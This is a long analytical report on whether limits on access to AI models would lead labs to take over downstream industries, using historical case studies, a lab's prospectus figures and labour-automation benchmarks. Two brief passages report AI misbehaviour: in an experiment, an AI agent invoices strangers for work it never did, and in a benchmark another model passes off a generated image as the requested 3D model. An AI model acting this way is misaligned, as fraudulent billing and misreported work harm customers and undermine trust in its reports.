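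### Uranium enrichers sell the work and keep the machine

Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5%, and a bomb needs around 90%. The same kind of centrifuge can enrich uranium to either level, so governments guard centrifuge designs closely. The companies with the centrifuges still have not become power companies, so keeping a technology secret is not enough to push its owners into their customers' business.

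Uranium enrichers mostly haven't taken over the power industry. Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, and France's Orano sell enrichment as a service. A power company buys natural uranium, has it converted into a form that centrifuges can use, and delivers it to the plant. The enricher returns the enriched part and charges for the work, without giving the customer access to the centrifuges. An AI lab that worked this way would be selling a managed service.

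Urenco and Orano enrich uranium, but neither runs a fleet of power stations. Two German power companies, E.ON and RWE, have long held a third of Urenco between them. A nuclear power station costs billions and needs a site, a licence and a grid connection. Enrichment is a small part of the cost of the electricity, so owning centrifuges gives a company little advantage in generating it. AI may be different, because a model could eventually do most of the work in some businesses.

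Russia and China are exceptions, because a state-owned company in each country both enriches uranium and runs reactors. But Russia's Rosatom also sells enrichment abroad on a very large scale. It combines the two businesses because the Soviet state built both, not because it lacked buyers.

The closed system has leaked, but through a worker rather than a customer. In the 1970s, A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor on the centrifuge project, took designs home to Pakistan. A rule that gives access to everyone on the payroll would not have stopped him. Urenco's customers can't learn how to build a centrifuge from reactor fuel. An AI lab would be more exposed to its customers, because it would have to monitor even a managed service for distillation.

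### A chipmaker that promises not to compete

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes chips that other companies design. It has the most advanced production methods in the industry and doesn't share them with customers. It could presumably design phone or AI chips of its own, but since its founding in 1987 it has promised not to sell chips under its own name.

The promise makes business sense for TSMC. Apple, Nvidia and AMD have to show TSMC their designs long before the products go on sale, and they would hesitate to show them to a competitor. Apple once relied on Samsung to make the iPhone's processors while Samsung sold phones that competed with the iPhone, and in the 2010s it moved that work to TSMC. Apple had technical reasons for the move, but the rivalry probably counted against Samsung too. TSMC's factories also cost tens of billions of dollars and lose money when idle, and it can keep them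 busy more easily by making other companies' designs than by making its own.

A lab has similar reasons to stay neutral. It has expensive chips to keep in use, and its customers send it their clients' documents. But the leading labs already sell chatbots and coding tools, so like Samsung they compete with some of their customers and can't simply make TSMC's promise not to. They could still make that promise for one industry at a time, for example by agreeing to stay out of legal practice.

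TSMC has also faced an access limit. In 2020, new American export rules stopped it from making advanced chips for the Chinese company Huawei, which had provided roughly a seventh of its revenue the year before. Other customers took up the capacity, and TSMC's total revenue rose that year. It didn't start making phones or network equipment to replace the lost business. In the earlier worked example, this would mean that r, the share of sales lost for good, was close to zero. A lab with a shortage of chips and a queue of approved customers would be in much the same position.

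Intel led the world in chip manufacturing for decades, until the mid-2010s, and kept nearly all of its capacity for its own processors, though no security rule required it to. Evidently, the owner of the best production process can do very well by keeping it in-house, at least while its lead lasts. Intel later fell behind TSMC and struggled to attract outside customers to its factories. Intel's history fits Kantrowitz's argument that a lead can be worth hoarding, and TSMC's success doesn't refute that argument.

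### China's limits on rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals used, often in tiny quantities, in magnets, catalysts, batteries and electronics. In 2009, China mined 98% of the world's supply. In July 2010, it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%. By the following year, prices had risen between 10 and 45 times, depending on the metal, but factories inside China still had plenty of rare earths.

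China's limits on foreign access to rare earths exempted its own factories, much as a lab could limit outside access to its models but still use them in businesses it owns. If the worry about AI also applied here, we would expect Chinese manufacturers that depended on rare earths to take business from foreign ones.

Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, found the opposite. They ranked manufacturing industries by their reliance on hard-to-replace rare earths, then compared the more and less reliant industries before and after 2010. To measure innovation, they used GPT-4 to identify patents for ways to use the metals more efficiently or do without them.

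Outside China, an industry that was one standard deviation more exposed than average ended up with 7.4% more of these patents. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, which compounds to about 3% over eight years. Inside China, the more exposed industries showed no clear gain in patents or exports, and their productivity grew more slowly than other industries' did.

The patents show how this happened. Daesung Electric, a South Korean company, redesigned a position sensor to work without rare-earth magnets and cited the recent price rise as its reason. Toyota and Honda began work on products that used less of the metals as early as 2010, which they had not needed to do while prices were low.

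These results compare industries with each other, so they don't show that the restriction made foreign manufacturers better off. In Alfaro and colleagues' simulation of world trade, the restriction still left other countries worse off, though new technology offset nearly all of the loss. When they looked at the United States alone, the estimated effect on its exports was too small to distinguish from zero.

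In the same simulation, production in industries that depend on rare earths shifts heavily to China if nobody can invent a way round the shortage. Whether the owner of a limited input takes over an industry therefore depends on whether outsiders can adapt before they go out of business.

Foreign manufacturers had about five years of high prices to adapt before China dropped its export quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. They could also afford to wait, because a motor contains so little rare-earth metal that even a tenfold price rise may not ruin its maker. A start-up whose product is mostly another company's model lacks that protection, but it can switch much faster. California's Mountain Pass mine took until 2015 to reopen and soon closed again in a bankruptcy, whereas a software company can download an open-weight model in an afternoon.

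The manufacturers reduced their need for the metals more than they reduced China's control over them. China still does about 90% of the processing, which includes refining and making magnets. ORF America's *How China's Rare Earth Export Restrictions Triggered Diversification* identifies this stage as the real bottleneck and says complete independence is unlikely in the near term. In April 2025, China again restricted exports of six of the metals and of magnets made from them. IFP, an American think tank, suspects that China's recent controls may be partly intended to entrench its lead in the industries that use the metals. If so, Chinese officials have drawn a different lesson from 2010 than Alfaro and colleagues have.

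Indonesia's limits on nickel exports had a more predictable result. According to research by Kee and Xie (2025) that Alfaro and colleagues describe, they made nickel cheaper at home, which allowed smaller and less efficient firms that use steel to enter the market there. Similarly, a lab-owned business that gets a restricted model at cost might survive without being good at law or accounting, because it never has to pay the price an outsider would.

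### How close the cases come to AI

| Case | What made the input hard to sell | Could the owner sell a service instead? | Did buyers have substitutes? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington cannabis, 2014–15 | A 25% tax on sales between firms | Not studied | They could grow their own | About 12 points more integration in the long run, and lower output |
| Start-ups without patents | The risk of copying | Sometimes, through an alliance | Varied | More competed with established firms |
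| American steel in the 1940s | Price controls and rationing | Not recorded | Steel was scarce everywhere | Mergers, but nobody counted them |
| Uranium enrichment | Secrecy about centrifuges | Yes | Other enrichers | Urenco and Orano stayed out of electricity |
| TSMC | Secret methods, and from 2020 a ban on serving Huawei | Its whole business is a service | A few other chipmakers | It kept its promise and filled the gap with other customers |
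| Rare earths, 2010–15 | Chinese export limits | No | Few at first, more as firms innovated | Exposed industries outside China outgrew others |

The first three cases support the prediction that firms integrate when selling becomes harder, and the last three go against it. Owners took on the next stage of production when it was close to what they already did, as drying cannabis is to growing it. They didn't when they could sell finished work without revealing their secret, or when the next stage needed something expensive they lacked, such as a power station. The rare earths case also shows that outsiders with time and money may find a way around the limit before the owner can profit from it.

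The three-to-three split is weak evidence because there are only six cases, and they were chosen for their resemblance to the AI problem. Only two, cannabis and rare earths, let us compare outcomes before and after a rule changed. None involves an input as general as a frontier model, which could be useful in hundreds of industries. A centrifuge company that wanted to expand had one obvious industry to enter, while an AI lab can pick whichever is easiest.

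On this evidence, legal practice looks more like electricity generation, because a lab can sell drafting as a service but lacks the licences and clients to do the rest. Security software looks more like the cannabis industry. Anthropic already makes a code scanner, so it would have to change little to sell more security work under its own name, and some of the start-ups that would compete with it can't buy the best model at any price.

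## Check what AI labs have done since access was tightened

By the end of 2026, the leading labs were selling tools for coding, law, finance, design and security, and two of them had set up companies to install AI in other businesses. Most of this began before April 2026, when Anthropic first withheld a model on security grounds, so the limits can't have started most of it. The labs also seldom own businesses in the industries they sell to. The main exceptions belong to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also predate the limits.

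### What the labs have built and bought

The labs moved into coding first. Anthropic previewed Claude Code in February 2025 and released it fully in May, the same month that OpenAI launched its coding agent, Codex. Programmers use both in their jobs, though the products compete directly with Cursor.

In February 2026, Anthropic tried the same approach on office work. Its legal and financial tools, mostly plugins for the office assistant Claude Cowork, automated routine work with a lot of documents. Shares in RELX and Thomson Reuters, which sell research databases and software to lawyers, fell sharply. Brookings thinks investors probably overreacted, because most law and finance firms still want an outside vendor to check the software they depend on. The fall is also little evidence about legal practice itself, because law firms are mostly partnerships with no shares to sell, so investors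 were judging only the companies that supply them. That same month, OpenAI released Frontier, a platform where businesses build and supervise AI agents that carry out their office processes.

Anthropic launched Claude Design on 17 April, ten days after it announced Mythos. Claude Design turns written instructions into prototypes, slides and other visual work, and competes with design-software companies such as Figma. At launch, it ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which any paying customer could use, so a competitor could have built a similar tool on the same model.

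The labs began developing security tools before access was tightened. OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that searches code for flaws, in October 2025, and Anthropic previewed what is now Claude Security in February 2026. Google agreed in March 2025 to buy the cloud-security company Wiz for $32 billion.

Anthropic's best-known purchase is Coefficient Bio, a start-up of about ten people that used AI in drug research. Anthropic bought it in early April 2026 for a reported $400 million in stock. The deal looks more like expensive hiring than the purchase of a drug-discovery business, because Coefficient had no drugs on sale and its staff joined Anthropic's life-sciences team.

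Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs is a clearer case of ownership. Alphabet founded it in 2021 to discover drugs using Google DeepMind's models. In May 2024, DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and drug molecules fit together. Outsiders could use it only through a website and only for non-commercial research, while Isomorphic could use it to design drugs. The limit exempted the lab's own business, but that business came first, and protecting it was probably one reason for the limit. Within about six months, other groups had released similar models that drug companies could use commercially. Isomorphic also works with Eli Lilly and Novartis, so even a lab-owned drug company with special access to a model found partners useful.

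The largest new ventures sell services. In May 2026, OpenAI launched its Deployment Company with $4 billion in backing. Its engineers work alongside a customer's staff, learn how the business runs and build AI systems around it. Anthropic announced a $1.5 billion venture of the same type with the investment firms Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and Hellman & Friedman, which can offer the venture's services to the many companies they own. Microsoft and Amazon have set up similar units. These ventures are closest to managed services, but to a consulting firm such as Accenture, they are competitors part-owned by the labs.

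| Move | Date | Type | Before Mythos was restricted on 7 April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic Labs (Alphabet) | 2021 | Ownership | Yes |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Product | Yes |
| Wiz (Google) | Agreed March 2025 | Ownership | Yes |
| Codex (OpenAI) | May 2025 | Product | Yes |
| Aardvark (OpenAI) | October 2025 | Product | Yes |
| Legal and financial tools (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Product | Yes |
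| Frontier (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Product | Yes |
| Claude Security (Anthropic) | February 2026 | Product | Yes |
| Coefficient Bio (Anthropic) | Early April 2026 | Ownership on paper, hiring in practice | Yes, by days |
| Claude Design (Anthropic) | April 2026 | Product | No |
| Deployment Company (OpenAI) | May 2026 | Managed service | No |
| Venture with investment firms (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Managed service | No |

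### What Anthropic would lose by closing its API

Anthropic's prospectus, which it filed on 26 October 2026 before listing its shares, gives the best public figures on what API access is worth to a lab. Revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. Metered use, which customers pay for by the token, brought in $13.1 billion of the half-year's revenue and subscriptions $3.2 billion, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reported in *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). Metered use made up 80% of revenue, down from 83% in 2025.

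Metered use includes more than API access, because many companies also pay for Claude Code by the token. In February 2026, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. If that share held, and all of it was metered, API access would have made up about 62% of revenue in the first half, or roughly $10 billion. API access's real share may well be lower, since coding agents use so many tokens. On Anthropic's enterprise plan, users without Claude Code spend an average of under $75 a month, while the top 5% of those with it spend about 20 times as much.

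At the second quarter's pace, the API's 62% share of Anthropic's revenue would be worth almost $29 billion a year. Kirkland & Ellis, the world's highest-grossing law firm, took in about $9 billion in 2024. To replace its API revenue, Anthropic would need to own more than three firms of that size and pay their lawyers.

Its computing bills would continue in the meantime. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the prospectus lists seven computing contracts worth $630 billion in total, about 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion. Losing just over 8% of that revenue without cutting any costs would have wiped out the profit.

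That overstates the damage somewhat. Anthropic would save the fees it pays to resellers and could use the freed chips for other work. According to the prospectus, customers want more computing power than the company has, so the chips wouldn't sit idle for long. But Anthropic would have to earn as much from using them in its own products as it did from API customers, and those products would need many more users.

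Closing the API would also hurt the companies that Anthropic depends on. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. Anthropic owes these three at least $269 billion for computing. They have reason to keep Claude on sale, and they will influence how much computing capacity Anthropic can get in future.

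None of this protects a single industry very well, because a lab can cut off one industry without closing the whole API. Suppose Harvey spent half of its roughly $400 million in annual revenue on Anthropic's models. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the company's annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October 2026, so Harvey would account for 0.25% of it. Anthropic could cut off every legal-software company and lose little revenue. Its largest customers are in a stronger position, since the top five bring in about a quarter of its revenue.

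OpenAI would lose less by limiting outside access, because ChatGPT brings in most of its revenue. But Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.1 billion and its costs at $34 billion. OpenAI lost about $1.60 for every dollar it earned that year, so it could hardly afford to turn customers away.

### What the prospectus says about competition

The prospectus describes three generations of AI product: chatbots, copilots built into a single application, and "virtual collaborators" that take on a goal and work towards it for long periods. The third generation threatens software companies that build on Claude. A collaborator that can read a contract, check it against a client's earlier deals and mark up the changes does much of the work that lawyers would buy a legal application to do. It would compete with Harvey, and perhaps with junior lawyers, but Anthropic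 would be selling it to law firms.

Claude has spread through companies largely because individual programmers and professionals tried it and then persuaded their employers to buy it. According to 华尔街见闻, the filing warns that competitors with bigger consumer businesses could win these people over first. This gives Anthropic a reason to sell its own applications even if it never wants to displace a customer, because it can't rely on Cursor to introduce programmers to Claude rather than GPT.

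Running a law practice would also compete with research for chips. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop", or have AI build its successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A lab that believes this will want to use most of its spare computing power for the next model.

Money is less of an obstacle. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), on top of more than $130 billion it already held in June. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* suggests that the listing could lead Anthropic to buy a series of software partners, build Claude into their products and block other models. This is a forecast, but it describes how a lab could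 move downstream without limiting access. The motive would be to win distribution, much as Hart and Tirole's supplier buys a customer to stop it from buying elsewhere.

### Did the limits come first?

Nine of the twelve moves in the table came before Anthropic restricted Mythos, so the 2026 limits didn't cause them.

A possible exception is a move made in anticipation of limits, since a lab knows about its own limits before anyone else does. Anthropic may already have been planning to restrict Mythos when it bought Coefficient Bio a few days earlier, but it almost certainly wasn't when it launched Claude Code a year before. The table also lists only some well-known moves, so it can't show whether the labs have been expanding faster or slower since April.

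The three later moves don't fit the prediction well either. Claude Design ran on a model that its competitors could buy, and the deployment ventures install AI that customers could also get through the API. Ventures with several large investors take months to arrange, so the labs were probably working on them before April.

Low margins explain the early moves better. Anthropic earned 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the first quarter of 2025, when it previewed Claude Code. It was still earning less than 70 cents at the end of that year, just before it released the legal and financial tools. This fits Narayanan and Kapur's argument that selling tokens is a bad business. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that investors need $650 billion a year in revenue from AI products to earn a 10% return.

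By the second quarter of 2026, however, Anthropic was earning $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, and most of its revenue was still metered. Selling tokens turned out to be a better business than they expected, at least for now. Some of the improvement came from Claude Code, which sells a lot of tokens, so it isn't evidence that a lab could do as well by leaving applications to others. But if Anthropic makes a big move into a new industry in 2027, low revenue per chip will be a less convincing explanation than it was in 2025.

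Falling token prices add to the pressure on labs to sell applications. The price of Anthropic's restricted model fell by 68% between April and December 2026. As prices fall, a lab that charges by the token has to sell more tokens to maintain its revenue, while a lab that sells an application can charge for a finished result.

Labs also learn from having their own customers. A coding tool shows its maker which suggestions programmers accept, and an engineer who spends months at an insurance company learns how its experts judge a claim. Labs pay specialist firms a lot of money for tasks graded by experts, which they use in training. The leading labs promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but who owns the tests and grading standards that come out of a deployment depends on the contract. Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has advised buyers to ask an AI vendor whether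 it is keeping their data and whether it plans to enter their business. (Palantir sells a competing service, so it benefits from the suspicion.)

Anthropic's revenue is a second test. It rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, even though the company kept Mythos from almost everyone and the government took Fable 5 off the market for the last 18 days of June. This suggests that withholding its best model didn't make it much harder for Anthropic to sell access. We don't know how much it would have sold with Mythos on general release. But a company that is short of chips can use them all to serve its second-best model, as TSMC filled its factories after it lost Huawei as a customer.

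Growth slowed to about 45% in the third quarter, when Fable 5 was back on sale. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to OpenAI's stronger models and customers' dislike of several Claude releases, but also mentions the rule that lets Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. That rule is a security measure, so security may have reduced Anthropic's sales somewhat. Customers who left could go to OpenAI, which hurts Anthropic but doesn't give it a reason to buy companies in other industries, such as law firms.

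The prospectus also gives a rough idea of what stricter enforcement would cost. In the first nine months of 2026, 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, and some outside experts think much of this was distillation. Cutting off all these customers would have cost around $2 billion. Even if they all paid by the token, that is only 6–9% of metered revenue. A limit aimed accurately at distillation would therefore cost a lab a much smaller share of its access sales than the 27% it had to lose in the invented example earlier before it switched to a managed service.

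### Security compared with law and design

If limits on access push labs into an industry, the effect should appear first in cybersecurity, where the 2026 limits were tightest. After April, the labs' expansion there should have been faster than in law or design, which the limits hardly affected.

The public record doesn't show that limiting outside access pushed AI labs to take over whole industries. All three labs already had a security product or were buying a security company before the limits began. Afterward, all three shared their restricted models with vetted outsiders, and Anthropic moved Claude Security to a restricted model only later.

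In law, by contrast, Ambrogi counted four large AI companies that launched products for lawyers within five months. Anthropic also entered design at almost the same time as it restricted Mythos. Evidently, a lab may enter an industry even when no access limit stops it from selling its models there.

The comparison is flawed because the labs didn't choose at random which uses to limit. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities, and that skill also makes security an attractive business. So we would expect labs to expand faster in security even if the limits had no effect. They apparently didn't, which makes the comparison slightly stronger evidence against the prediction.

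Other differences between the industries work the opposite way, and might have made labs slower to expand in security whatever effect the limits had. A legal plugin consists largely of written instructions, and a lab can release one in weeks. A security product has to connect to a customer's systems, and the customer wants support at any hour when something goes wrong. Criminals could also misuse a lab's own scanner, which may be why Anthropic waited before giving Claude Security a stronger model.

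Eight months is also a short time. Google took about a year to complete its purchase of Wiz, so a lab that decided in April 2026 to buy a large security company might not own it yet. The cannabis growers adjusted within weeks, but they already had both halves of the business.

The biggest problem with this comparison is that the limits still let in the largest security companies, which are the customers a lab would have to take business from, and the two 13-day limits hardly delayed anyone. The comparison is therefore reasonable evidence that a limit with many vetted partners doesn't cause a takeover, but it provides very little evidence about what would happen if a rule shut out CrowdStrike for three years.

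Researchers could get better evidence within the security industry by comparing the sales of start-ups that pass the labs' vetting with those of similar start-ups that fail it. If the rejected start-ups lose most of their customers to Claude Security, the limit is helping Anthropic take over part of the industry. If those customers go to CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks instead, the limit is still hurting small firms, but the companies that gain are the labs' largest security customers.

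## Estimate how much of an industry a lab could take over

Eight months of evidence can't settle what a stricter access limit would do, so anyone judging one has to estimate how much business a lab could win. Five questions, asked of one industry at a time, give a rough answer:

1. What share of the industry's costs pays for work that a model can do?
2. Which complementary assets, such as clients or equipment, would stay scarce?
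3. What licences does the work require, and who pays when it goes wrong?
4. How much money and time does entry take?
5. What else could the lab earn with the same computing power?

The first answer is easy to misread, because outsiders can usually buy a good model too. A lab's cost advantage over them is roughly

s × (a − b),

where s is the share of costs that goes on work of a kind models do, a is the fraction of that work the lab's own model can handle, and b is the fraction the best model on sale can handle. If half of an industry's costs are desk work, and the lab's model can do 40% of it while outsiders' models can do 20%, the lab saves 10% of costs, minus what it spends on chips. If outsiders can buy the same model, the advantage is zero, even in an industry that AI could automate completely.

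### Why the inventor often isn't the one who profits

In *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, Teece (1986) tried to explain why companies that invent something often make less from it than their imitators or suppliers do. His main example in a revised version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, is the CAT scanner, which makes cross-sectional images of the body. EMI, a British company better known for records, launched the scanner in the United States in 1973, and its engineer shared a Nobel Prize in 1979 for inventing it. EMI was slow to realise that hospitals needed a lot of training and servicing to use such a complicated machine. General Electric and Technicare already sold and serviced medical equipment, and anyone could take a scanner apart and copy its main features. By 1978 Technicare had overtaken EMI, and General Electric soon overtook Technicare. The collapse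 of the scanner business forced EMI into a takeover in 1979.

Teece advises that if an invention is hard to copy and many companies can supply the assets the inventor lacks, the inventor should contract with them and save the cost of building those assets. If the invention is easy to copy and success depends on a specialised asset, such as a trained sales force, the inventor should own that asset, provided it has the cash and its competitors can't get the asset first. If another company already controls the asset, that company may take most of the profit whatever the inventor does.

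AI labs' models are mostly easy to copy, since rivals match them within months. Teece would therefore advise labs to buy scarce assets, but in most industries someone else owns them. Azoulay and colleagues list six assets that protect the leading labs, including computing power, private training data and what a lab learns from its users. These help a lab build and run models and would be hard for a newcomer to collect, but they don't include assets specific to other industries, such as operating theatres or client lists.

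The same reasoning helps predict which existing firms are vulnerable. A consultancy whose main asset is 500 analysts who summarise documents will struggle once anyone can rent that skill from an AI lab. A hospital with the only emergency department in town may gain, because several labs will compete to sell it a model while its patients have nowhere else to go.

Teece also noticed that an inventor can buy complementary assets before announcing the invention, while they are still cheap. A lab knows what its unreleased model can do before anyone else does, so keeping the test results secret as well as restricting the model would give it more time to buy these assets. Anthropic gave up this advantage with Mythos by announcing the model's abilities on the same day it restricted access.

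### What the Remote Labor Index measures

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best general evidence on how much work a model can do. It collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the website Upwork, including architectural plans, product designs and animated advertisements. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours (average 29) and cost $200 (average $633). An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent's work passes if most judges think it meets the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it.

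In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, while the next best model in the comparison, Anthropic's own Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. A single release may therefore leave an estimate of what models can do badly out of date.

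A model can complete a project acceptably and still lose money on it. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If Fable 5.2 spent that much every time, each accepted project would cost about $363, including the money spent on rejected ones. That is well below the average price freelancers charged but above the median.

These figures also allow a rough answer to the fifth question. A lab could sell $150 of tokens to a freelancer, or do the project itself and collect an average of $261 per attempt (41.3% of $633). The extra $111 would have to cover finding clients, checking the work and dealing with failures. On a $200 project, the lab would collect an average of only $83 per attempt, so it would earn more by selling the tokens.

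A lab would therefore want the big jobs. The Center for AI Safety found that models do no worse on projects that take people longer. But the calculation assumes that models pass expensive projects as often as cheap ones. In 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects but earned only 1.2% of the money available, so the projects it completed paid less than average.

The lab would still need people to check the results. An AI judge that the Center tried passed nearly three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human judges did. For one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of the 3D model the client wanted. The human judges in the original study needed only about 11 minutes per project, but they had a professional's version to compare it with, which a business wouldn't have.

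### Completing projects and running a firm

In every project on the index, somebody had already found the client, agreed a price and written down what the client wanted. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work whose results take time to judge, and work that involves talking to clients or managing a team, which is a large part of a manager's job.

Experiments with AI-run businesses have gone much worse than the index would suggest. Andon Labs, a research company, had Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 had lost money after 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89, but sold nothing. Most human founders would also lose money in their first three days, so this is a harsh test.

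The models' behaviour in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) is more worrying. Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a computer and $300, and told it to make as much money as possible. None had any revenue after 72 hours, and one, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. A lab whose subsidiary did this to real customers could face fraud claims, and it has far more money to lose than the subsidiary.

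Models may do better with a business that already works. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the AI company Skyfall bought three businesses and put its Steve-001 system in charge. Monthly revenue grew by 127.7% at one, while at another it was still 3% below its level at purchase. Three businesses are too few to prove much, but Teece's theory would predict that they would do better than Andon Labs' start-ups, because a buyer gets existing customers and a product. A lab that wanted to enter an industry would probably do better to buy a firm than to start one.

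### Software tools

Software looks like the easiest industry for a lab to enter. It needs few licences, a small team can launch a product in months, and models are very good at programming. The Decoder reported that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to finish a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. But Stripe was a customer, so a company outside the lab got the benefit.

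Writing code also accounts for only part of a software company's spending. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, spent around 15% of its revenue on research and development in its 2025 financial year and 35% on sales and marketing, according to its annual report. If Anthropic had kept Fable 5.2 for itself and everyone else had used Opus 5.5, it would have had a lead of 20 percentage points on the Remote Labor Index. With a budget like Salesforce's, Anthropic would have saved about 20% of its development spending, or 3% of revenue, and 10% of revenue if models could help equally with sales. Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE, a test of software engineering, is even smaller, at 69.9% to 65.5%.

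Existing software companies also hold their customers' records. A bank won't move ten years of customer data to a new system just because that system was cheap to write. Coding tools have less of this protection, because the code belongs to the customer and a programmer can switch tools in an afternoon.

A lab that enters an industry will most likely do so by selling a product. Labs could well take over half of the revenue from coding tools, where the model does most of what the customer pays for, and much less from software that stores a company's records. They would have little reason to close their APIs to do this, because a coding tool is largely another way to sell tokens.

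### Quantitative trading

A trading firm that uses its own money doesn't need clients, and the need for clients is the obstacle that protects most other industries. Such a firm can also earn a lot with few people. Jane Street, one of the largest, made $20.5 billion in net trading revenue in 2024 with roughly 3,000 employees.

Chips are hardly a constraint on trading. If 10,000 listed companies each publish four reports a year of 100,000 tokens, Fable 5.2 could read them all once for $32,000 at its public price. Reading each one a thousand times would cost $32 million, which is very little for Jane Street. Trading would therefore be an attractive use of scarce computing power if the model's forecasts were good enough. As discussed earlier, an edge in trading is also worth most to a firm that doesn't share it.

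Winning half the industry would be much harder. Abramovitch estimates the industry's annual revenue at $200 billion, so a lab would need about five times Jane Street's revenue. Much of the industry's revenue comes from market making, which means constantly offering to buy and sell, and the fastest firms react within microseconds. A large language model takes seconds to answer. Slower strategies suit it better, but they stop working when a firm puts too much money into them, because its own trades move the price. Renaissance Technologies has kept its famously profitable Medallion fund to around $10 billion for years, presumably for this reason.

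The licensing requirements are manageable for a firm that trades its own money through brokers, and stricter for a market maker. Either kind of firm risks very large losses. In August 2012, faulty software cost Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes and nearly destroyed the company.

A lab would also have a conflict of interest that an ordinary trading firm doesn't. Banks and listed companies send unpublished documents to Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's data-retention rule lets it keep many of those documents for a while. If it opened a hedge fund, these customers would worry about who could see their documents, however strict the internal barriers were. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its API sales, estimated earlier at roughly $29 billion a year, the fund would have to make up about $2.9 billion a year in revenue before the lab gained anything.

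A lab is more likely to own a business in this industry than in the other three, perhaps through a separate fund with an established trading firm as a partner. A few per cent of the industry's revenue seems achievable, which would still be a very good business.

### Drug discovery

DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen estimated in 2016 that a company spends about $1.4 billion for each drug that reaches the market, including the cost of failures but not the cost of capital. About 31% of this goes on work before human trials, and only around 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval. A model that made the early work free would save that 31%. A model that doubled the approval rate by choosing better molecules could save nearly half, because the company would fund far fewer failures for each success.

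A restricted model may not perform much better than an ordinary one. Anthropic tested models on designing proteins that attach to a given target. Mythos 5.2, which only vetted users can buy, scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. But outsiders normally have to use models with the safeguards on. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that AI researchers quickly objected when Fable 5 began sending some biology questions to an older model. For a biotechnology start-up that fails Anthropic's vetting, the safeguards could matter much more than the difference between the two models, though vetted drug companies can avoid most of the problem.

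Clinical trials remain the main barrier. They take years even if the molecule is perfect, and they need hospitals and patients. The company that sells the drug is also liable if it injures someone. Teece pointed out that a new drug needs a specialised channel to reach doctors, which established drug companies have and AI labs don't.

This favours a joint venture or a licence, the route that Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has taken with its partners. The lab's share of revenue would be small. If it found half of all new drugs and received a 10% royalty on them, it would get 5% of the revenue from new drugs, and most of that would take about a decade to arrive. The lab could influence which diseases get treatments long before it came close to taking over the industry, as measured here.

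### Hospital care

American hospitals took in about $1.5 trillion in 2023, according to the federal government's health accounts. The American Hospital Association puts staff at 56% of their costs, but many of those staff do physical work, such as turning patients over or performing surgery. Administration's share of spending is a better guide to how much of the work a model could do soon, and Himmelstein and colleagues (2014) estimated it at about 25% for US hospitals. With the same 20-point lead as before, a lab-owned hospital would save about 5% of its costs.

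That would be a meaningful gain for a hospital, but owning hospitals is a slow way to get it. HCA Healthcare, the country's largest for-profit hospital chain, had about $65 billion in revenue in 2023. After more than half a century of building and buying hospitals, it has roughly 4% of the market. A lab would need to own nearly twelve companies of that size to have half the market.

Regulation would slow it down further. EMI's scanner business suffered in 1977 when the US government began requiring approval for expensive hospital equipment under certificate-of-need rules. About 35 states still have such rules for hospitals or their equipment. Doctors and nurses also need licences, and a hospital would probably be sued if it let a model make a fatal mistake.

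A lab would probably end up offering hospitals a managed service that handles billing, records and perhaps a first reading of scans. It can sell this to every hospital chain, whereas owning one chain would make the others suspicious.

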